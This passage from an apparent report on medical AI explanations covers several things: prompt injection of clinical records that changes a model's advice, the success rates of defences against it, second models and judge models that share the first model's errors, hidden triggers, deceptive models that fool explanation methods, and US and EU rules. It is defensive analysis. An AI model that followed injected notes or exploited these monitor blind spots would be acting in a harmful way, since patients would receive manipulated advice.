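Separating data from instructions did little here, probably because most of the passages contained no instruction to ignore. Delimiters had no measurable benefit, and Meta-SecAlign lowered accuracy on untouched records to 61.9%, from 81.4% with the ordinary Llama model. With the best existing defence for each attack, both kinds of instruction failed completely, but the note citing an expert consensus, which looks like something a consultant might write, still succeeded in 31% of cases with Qwen and 44% with Llama.

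Filters did better, but PromptGuard 2 and DataSentinel give no answer for a record they flag. An attacker who can't change the answer may therefore still be able to block it, a risk the table does not show. Neither filter reduced accuracy on clean exam questions, but real notes are full of copied text and abrupt orders, which could set the filters off more often. *MPIB* (2026), a benchmark of medical prompt injections, includes a gentler filter, a small language model that neutralises instructions in retrieved documents before the main model reads them.

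Sakib and colleagues' own defence, in the last row, starts from the finding that the model often rejected an injected passage it had just followed. It did so in 84% to 89% of such cases when they showed it the passage separately and asked whether the patient's findings supported it. *When helpfulness backfires* similarly reports that five leading models complied with illogical requests about equivalent drugs in up to 100% of cases, although they had the knowledge to recognise the error.

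The defence turns this into a procedure:

1. One language model sorts the sentences of the record into findings, such as a blood result, and judgements, such as a diagnosis or a recommendation.
2. A second step asks whether any judgement in the record supports the system's answer. If none does, the answer stands.
3. Otherwise, a checker compares each judgement with the findings, without seeing the answer.
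4. The software removes the judgements that fail, and the system decides again.

In one case, an injected note had changed the advice for a newborn exposed to HIV from preventive medication to reassurance. The findings did not support the note, so the software removed it, and the system recommended the medication again.

The defence barely affected accuracy on clean records, and Sakib and colleagues report that it also worked against attackers who knew about it. It was less effective on free-text advice from the *MPIB* benchmark, where it cut harmful answers from 27–33% to 12–20%. It also relies on the findings being true. The checker could accept an invented D-dimer result as evidence, because the result is a finding rather than a judgement. Catching it requires comparing the result with the laboratory system.

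A hospital can address the problem earlier by limiting the model to the hospital's own signed chart entries and an approved library, and keeping it from searching the open web. But doctors copy text from outside letters into their notes, and patients bring scans from other clinics, so some untrusted text will always get in. Sakib and colleagues did not study how injected text reaches a record, and none of the experiments here measured how much restricting sources would help.

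### When the second model makes the same mistake

Using a second model to check the first has had mixed results. Clusmann and colleagues had a second copy of each model re-examine the image, search for malicious content and correct the first answer if necessary, but this did not solve the problem for three of the four models. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a prompt that demanded ethical behaviour reduced successful attacks from 64.8% to 27.8%.

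Larger groups of models don't necessarily resist attacks better. With Llama, attacks succeeded more often against MDAgents than against a single model (60.9% vs. 52.2%). All members of a team read the same record. Most members agreed on a wrong answer in about a fifth of the records without an attack, and in almost two-thirds with an attack.

Paul, Shovo and colleagues (2026), in *Coupled or Independent?*, measured how much such shared errors hide. Their system judges whether a skin lesion is cancer in two ways. One part retrieves similar photographs and takes the majority diagnosis, and the other is a vision-language model that reasons about the image and the retrieved cases. An alarm goes off when the two disagree. Let $p_1$ be the share of cases in which exactly one part is wrong and $p_2$ the share in which both are. With only two possible diagnoses, two wrong answers must be the same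 answer, so the alarm catches

$$\frac{p_1}{p_1+p_2}$$

of the cases with an error. On 344 photographs with misleading text in them, both parts were wrong in 55% of all cases when the software cropped the image to the lesion before searching. That was 71% of the cases with an error, so the alarm caught only 29%. When the software searched with the whole image, shrinking it made the text too small for the retrieval part to read reliably, and the alarm caught 57%.

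The checker should use different evidence from the model it checks. A supervisor that reads the same manipulated scan can be misled by the same text. Sakib and colleagues' checker instead compares each judgement with findings extracted in a separate step. A lookup in the laboratory system is even more independent because it involves no language model.

### What a hospital can monitor

Once a model is in use, the hospital can't run all four tests on every case, but it can check every rationale for three warning signs.

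| Warning sign | Automatic check | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claim | Look up each finding in the chart | True findings that had no influence on the answer, and forged chart entries |
| Missing citation | Require an identifier for each claim | Real sources that don't support the claim |
| Reason contradicts answer | Compare the side, diagnosis, drug and dose in both | A false reason that fits a false answer |

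The third check is suited to catching mix-ups of left and right, which Bhowal and Mahanta's results suggest are a weak point. It would miss many cases like the surgical videos, in which the models misdescribed the bleeding and then gave a verdict consistent with that description.

As with manipulated scans, most individual alarms will be false if attacks are rare. The weekly rate of unsupported claims is more informative, especially after the vendor updates the model. The hospital should also rerun the rewording, hint and deletion tests on a fixed set of questions at every update, because the results for one version don't apply to the next. For example, OpenAI reported lower monitorability of stated reasoning for its 2026 frontier model in *Safety overview: GPT‑6 Astra*.

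### One language model judging another

Deciding whether a paragraph in a guideline supports a recommendation requires judgement, unlike looking up a blood result. Clinicians would take too long to read thousands of rationales, and many researchers therefore use a language model instead. Ji and colleagues had one decide whether each rationale acknowledged the hint, and people checked a subset of its decisions. Afolabi and colleagues searched for keywords instead. They found no errors in the sample they checked by hand, but admit that the search may miss subtle acknowledgements.

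*Regulatory Science Challenges for Generative AI Applications in Medical Devices* (Garcia and Badano, 2024), a presentation by two FDA researchers, lists scale and support for human reviewers as advantages of using a model as evaluator, and burdensome validation and "inter-model leakage" as disadvantages. The slides don't define inter-model leakage, but one plausible reading is that the judge and the model under test share training data or errors. This can easily happen, as in Sakib and colleagues' test on free-text advice, where the judge that rated the harm, Qwen3.8-27B, also powered some of the systems it rated.

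A judge can also be wrong in a predictable direction, which distorts the totals. Suppose it recognises 90% of the rationales that mention a hint and wrongly credits 10% of those that don't. If 20% really mention it, the judge reports 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 80% = 26%. With $q$ for the reported share, $s$ for the first rate and $e$ for the second, the true share is

$$p=\frac{q-e}{s-e}=\frac{0.26-0.10}{0.90-0.10}=0.20.$$

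The hospital can estimate $s$ and $e$ by having clinicians label a few hundred rationales without seeing the judge's decisions. It needs new labels when either model changes, and the sample should include wrong answers with fluent reasons, since those are the cases a judge is most likely to pass. The correction works only for totals, so a doctor can't use it to check whether the judge was right about one patient.

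The judge is also a language model, so injected text can reach it through the rationale or the record. It should receive one claim and one source at a time, and its approval alone should never release advice that the chart contradicts. For the man with the swollen calf, the missing D-dimer result should block the rationale even if the judge approves it.

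## What US and EU rules require

Neither US nor EU law sets a test for whether a medical AI explanation is consistent, faithful or hard to manipulate. Most rules apply to the whole device and cover the explanation only as part of it. The FDA researchers' consistency test for mammography heatmaps is not a legal requirement.

Statutes and regulations bind manufacturers. FDA guidance explains how the agency interprets the law, and a company may satisfy the law in another way. Companies still have reason to follow the guidance, because FDA reviewers can hold up an application until the company answers their questions.

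### The US test of independent review

The US statute that comes closest to regulating explanations is the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. As FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains, it removes some software from the legal definition of a medical device. To qualify, software has to meet four criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images or signals.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
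3. It supports a healthcare professional's decisions or gives that professional recommendations.
4. Its purpose includes letting the professional "independently review the basis" for the recommendations, so that nobody relies primarily on the software.

Heatmap products analyse images, so the first criterion keeps them under FDA regulation. CITI Program, a provider of research training, calls this criterion a "bright line". The fourth criterion therefore matters mainly for risk scores and language models that work from the patient's record.

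The statute does not require vendors to explain their software's recommendations, but software that does not show its reasoning must go through FDA as a device. Software that shows the basis for each recommendation and meets the other criteria is exempt from device regulation. FDA may then never examine the explanations that qualified the software for the exemption, although it can still act if it decides that the software is a device.

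The fourth criterion also requires less than fidelity. For the man with the swollen calf, the software could list his operation, his oxygen level and the missing D-dimer result. His doctor could then judge the diagnosis from those facts, even if the model reached it some other way. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA guidance recommends that the software or its labelling state the intended use, the patient population, the required inputs and, in plain language, how the developer built and validated the algorithm. The National Law Review adds that the software should show relevant facts about the patient, including what is unknown. This information helps a doctor check a recommendation, but a vendor could provide it without testing whether the stated reasons influenced the answer.

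FDA issued the current version of its clinical decision support guidance on 29 January 2026, replacing one from 6 January. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, the agency will now not enforce device rules against otherwise exempt software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. FDA also dropped most of the language that automatically excluded software for urgent decisions. Instead, it will consider time pressure and the level of automation when it applies the fourth criterion, the National Law Review reports. A sepsis alert that requires action within minutes could therefore fail that criterion, however detailed its rationale, because the doctor has no time to review it.

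### Cybersecurity and the AI guidance

Since March 2023, Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has applied to devices that contain software, can connect to the internet, and could be vulnerable to attack. Their manufacturers must give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, maintain processes that provide reasonable assurance of security, supply patches, and submit a software bill of materials.

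The section covers the software that computes, stores and displays a heatmap, because that software is part of the device, even though the text doesn't mention AI or explanations. If an intruder can swap overlays in the product's storage, the manufacturer has a vulnerability to address. A hidden trigger is a harder case because the bill of materials would not reveal it.

The FDA's premarket cybersecurity guidance recommends a threat model (a description of who might attack the device and how), a security risk assessment and test results. A manufacturer could follow the guidance while considering only attacks that cause a false diagnosis, so a hospital should ask whether the threat model also includes forged explanations.

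The FDA published draft guidance on AI-enabled device software in January 2025. The draft covers threats specific to AI, such as poisoned training data and inputs altered to deceive the model, and recommends monitoring performance after release. It does not set a minimum standard that explanations must meet.

Ramnath and Narayanan argue in *If Your AI Can't Explain Itself, Can FDA Authorize It?* that several such documents together create "an effective explainability standard". They describe letters in which FDA asks how a model produces its output, and delays of six months to a year while companies respond. But their example is hypothetical, and they treat FDA's 2021 guiding principles for good machine learning practice as mandatory, which they are not. The products on the market, at least until October 2023, also count against their argument, since "no explanation" was the most common category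 among the 104 imaging products described earlier.

### An update that changes only the heatmaps

Suppose a company sells a chest X-ray product with Grad-CAM++ heatmaps. After it retrains the model, accuracy stays at 94% but the heatmaps move. This is realistic, because in Elangovan and Ting's experiment, described earlier, InceptionV3's Grad-CAM++ maps changed during training even on X-rays it classified correctly both times. The average overlap for COVID-19 was 0.404. Across all five classes, the centre of the heat moved by an average of 13.6% of the image's diagonal, or about 67 mm on a square X-ray 350 mm wide.

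Most US devices of this kind reach the market through a 510(k), an application that compares the product with one already on sale. Under FDA's regulations, the company needs a new 510(k) if a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The company makes that judgement itself and keeps a record of it. If accuracy is unchanged, it may decide that it doesn't need a new 510(k). That decision would be harder to defend if the company claims in the labelling that the heatmap locates the disease, or if its original application relied on a study of radiologists who used the heatmaps.

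The company may also have a predetermined change control plan. Section 515C of the same Act lets FDA authorise a plan for future changes, which the company can then make without a new application. FDA's guidance, reissued in August 2025, recommends that a plan describe the changes, the protocol for developing and testing them, and their benefits and risks. The guidance is not binding, but the company has to follow an authorised plan. The plan's acceptance criteria therefore determine what happens to the heatmaps. The criteria in this table are invented.

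| Acceptance criteria in the plan | Result for this update |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity and specificity only | The company can release it without checking the heatmaps |
| Also, the hottest point lies inside the outlined disease in at least 80% of reference cases | The company can release it if the new heatmaps still mark the disease |
| Also, the new heatmaps overlap the old ones by at least 0.6 for every disease | The company cannot release it under the plan |

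The last criterion would detect the change but could also block an improvement. A better plan would be to use the middle criterion as the pass mark and send every case with low overlap to a radiologist.

### The EU's two regulations

In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation (MDR) already requires manufacturers to validate their software, manage its risks, protect it against unauthorised access, collect data after sale and report serious incidents. It also forbids claims that could mislead users about a device's performance. None of these rules is specific to explanations, but the ban on misleading claims might apply to a vendor that advertises heatmaps it knows to be unfaithful.

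The AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems. An AI medical device is high-risk if the MDR requires an examination by a notified body, an independent organisation that assesses products. This includes most diagnostic software. The notified body checks the device against both regulations in one assessment, and the manufacturer can keep a single set of technical documents.

These duties do not apply to medical devices yet. The 2026 Omnibus, a package of amendments that entered into force on 27 July, postponed them to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. They apply from 2 December 2027 to the separate list of high-risk uses in Annex III of the Act. Products already on sale when the duties take effect generally come under them only if their design changes significantly. The rules could change before 2028, because the European Commission proposed in December 2025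 to move medical devices to a part of the Act where most of these requirements would not apply directly.

| AI Act | Main duty | Does it cover the explanation? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 13, transparency | Hospitals must be able to interpret the output, and the instructions must describe any features that help explain it | Yes, but only "where applicable", and without a test of fidelity |
| Article 15, robustness and cybersecurity | The system must resist outsiders' attempts to alter its use, outputs or performance | Probably, if a heatmap counts as an output |
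| Article 72, post-market monitoring | The manufacturer must collect performance data and check that the system still complies | Indirectly, because compliance includes Article 13 |
| Article 86, right to an explanation | A person affected by certain decisions can ask the organisation that made them for an explanation | It covers the AI's role in the decision, not the accuracy of a heatmap |

Article 15 is better read as requiring defences against perturbations that change a model's explanation but not its prediction, because an attacker who moves a heatmap has altered an output and the article's list of attacks is not exhaustive. A manufacturer could argue otherwise, since the listed examples include poisoned training data and inputs designed to make the model "make a mistake", and these perturbations cause no mistake in the diagnosis. Article 15 mainly concerns outsiders, so it is a poor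 fit for a vendor that manipulates its own explanations.

Many patients will have no right to an explanation under Article 86, which applies only to the uses in Annex III. These include emergency triage but not diagnostic imaging in general. A patient whom a triage system placed at the back of the queue might be able to demand an explanation from the hospital, but the article would not cover someone whose X-ray was misread. EU data protection law gives people a separate right to information about fully automated decisions, but this rarely helps when a doctor has made the diagnosis.

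The company would first have to determine whether the chest X-ray update needs the notified body's approval under the MDR. From 2028, the AI Act will also require a new assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning an unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. An update that leaves radiologists unable to interpret the heatmaps could meet this definition. For systems that continue to learn, Article 43(4) exempts changes that the manufacturer planned and documented at the first assessment, much as a US change control plan does.

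*A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) argues that documents should record what kind of change was made to a model, how much of the model it affected and whether it is permanent, not just that the model "was updated". Even such a record would not show how the change affected the heatmaps unless the company measured it.

### What the public record shows

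Dolin and colleagues write that only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools include a post-deployment surveillance plan. The figure appears to come from *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, 2024). They read the FDA's public summaries for 692 AI devices and found that 9.0%, or about 62, contained a prospective study for post-market surveillance.

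That finding is narrower than the one Dolin and colleagues report. A manufacturer can monitor its product without running a prospective study, and it can have a plan that the public summary leaves out. The 9% therefore reflects only what the public can see and probably understates how much monitoring takes place. It does not show how many manufacturers monitor explanations.

Incident reports do not fill the gap. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 943 adverse events recorded in FDA's database between 2010 and 2023 and linked to 823 AI devices. The database can't capture a gradual decline in performance, because that is not an adverse event. A forged heatmap beside a correct diagnosis would probably go unreported for the same reason.

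In Europe, it can be hard even to find out which medical software uses AI. The Greek news site Newsbeast describes a 2026 study of 1,546 software entries in the EU's device database. The researchers identified 386 products with AI functions, but only 28 of them could be identified as AI from the database alone.

### AEGIS, a procedure for releasing updates

Under the rules, manufacturers decide which measurements should stop an update. Researchers at the Karolinska Institutet in Sweden developed AEGIS, which turns that decision into a fixed procedure. It appeared as a preprint in March 2026 and in *npj Digital Medicine* on 13 October. AEGIS supports the manufacturer's decision and, as Newsbeast points out, does not replace regulatory approval.

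The researchers tested it on a model that detects sepsis from intensive care records. They kept 4,067 patients as a fixed test set, retrained the model repeatedly and checked each version in this order:

1. **Reject** it if sensitivity, the share of sepsis cases it detects, is below 0.65.
2. Send it for **clinical review** if sensitivity is below 0.66, specificity is below 0.60, or sensitivity has fallen more than 0.015 below that of the first approved version.
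3. Give **conditional approval**, with closer monitoring, if 30% to 70% of the monitored inputs have drifted or if a trustworthiness check fails.
4. Otherwise, **approve** it.

A separate alarm covers the version already in use, so a manufacturer can learn at the same time that a new version is ready and that the old one is failing.

The process considers explanations only at the third step, the trustworthiness check, which includes a score for how strongly SHAP importance is concentrated in the top features. This is a weak test because the score may not change if an update replaces blood pressure with insurance status among the top five features, as long as those five still hold 60% of the importance. A failed check also leads only to conditional approval, so the manufacturer would still release the model.

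The sepsis test covered 11 versions, and the researchers designed the last five to trigger particular decisions. The first approved version had a sensitivity of 0.723. Version 7 (counting from 0) scored 0.702, a drop of 0.021, and went to clinical review. Version 8 scored 0.697, a drop of 0.026, but received approval, although under the preprint's rules it should also have gone to review. The drift limits also leave a gap. If 80% of inputs change, the drift triggers neither conditional approval nor the alarm, which requires a change in more than 90%.

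Written rules and a complete log make such errors easier to find than a committee's unrecorded judgement would. A manufacturer could also easily add the heatmap criteria from the chest X-ray example to the second step, so that a clinician reviews any large change in the explanations before release.

A second test, on brain tumour scans, shows a risk of judging updates by a fixed set of cases. The fixed set contained only patients who had already been treated. When the researchers began adding scans from before surgery to the training data, AEGIS approved the first new version but rejected the next five because they scored below the released version on the fixed set, even though scores on the incoming scans rose as high as 0.93. A reference set for explanations could block useful updates in the same way if nobody adds new kinds of patients to it.

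### Should regulators fix the explanation method?

Elangovan and Ting propose that manufacturers name the explanation method in their applications, that monitoring after sale confirm that hospitals use the same method, and that any change of method require new validation. Otherwise, a company could get clearance with Grad-CAM and later switch to LayerCAM, and clinicians would see explanations that no regulator had reviewed. Naming the method takes little effort, and an auditor needs to know it to recompute a heatmap.

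Fixing the explanation method has drawbacks. A company might keep a poor method to avoid the work of validating a better one. Elangovan and Ting suggest using change control plans, which could solve this by setting out in advance the tests a new method must pass. A dishonest vendor could also design a model to fool a fixed method, as Slack and colleagues' deceptive models showed. In Elangovan and Ting's experiment, the heatmaps moved because the model changed while the method stayed the same. Regulators would therefore also need to fix the layer, the baseline and other settings, and ask for results on a reference set after each update.

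Some researchers object more fundamentally that regulators should concentrate on performance. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argue that current methods can't tell a clinician whether to trust an individual result. A heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced the model but not why they mattered, so the clinician has to guess the reason and may assume it is a sensible one. They recommend thorough validation instead, but accept that explanations can help developers and auditors find faults. In the same year, Babic and colleagues argued in *Science* that regulators should focus on whether systems are safe and effective when people use them. Elangovan and Ting cite both papers as saying that clinical adoption requires trustworthy explanations, which is largely the opposite of what the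 papers argue.

In a 2022 reply in *The Lancet Digital Health*, Reddy defended explainability as important for trust and accountability. Trust alone is a weak argument, because clinicians also trust explanations of wrong results. Accountability is a stronger one, because a validation study can miss a fault when its data contain the same shortcut the model learned, as with the pneumothorax models that relied on chest drains. Testing on patients without drains would reveal the problem, but someone has to suspect it first, and a heatmap can raise that suspicion.

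The evidence from clinicians supports Ghassemi and colleagues' view of what to show at the bedside. In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, heatmaps did little to protect clinicians from a biased model, so the case for requiring every product to display one is weak. The case for requiring manufacturers to test any explanation they choose to display is stronger, because clinicians may act on it. Some manufacturers might then remove explanations to avoid the tests. Removing a vague heatmap would do little harm, but removing citations that a doctor can check would be a loss, so regulators would have to keep citation tests simple enough that manufacturers continue to provide citations.
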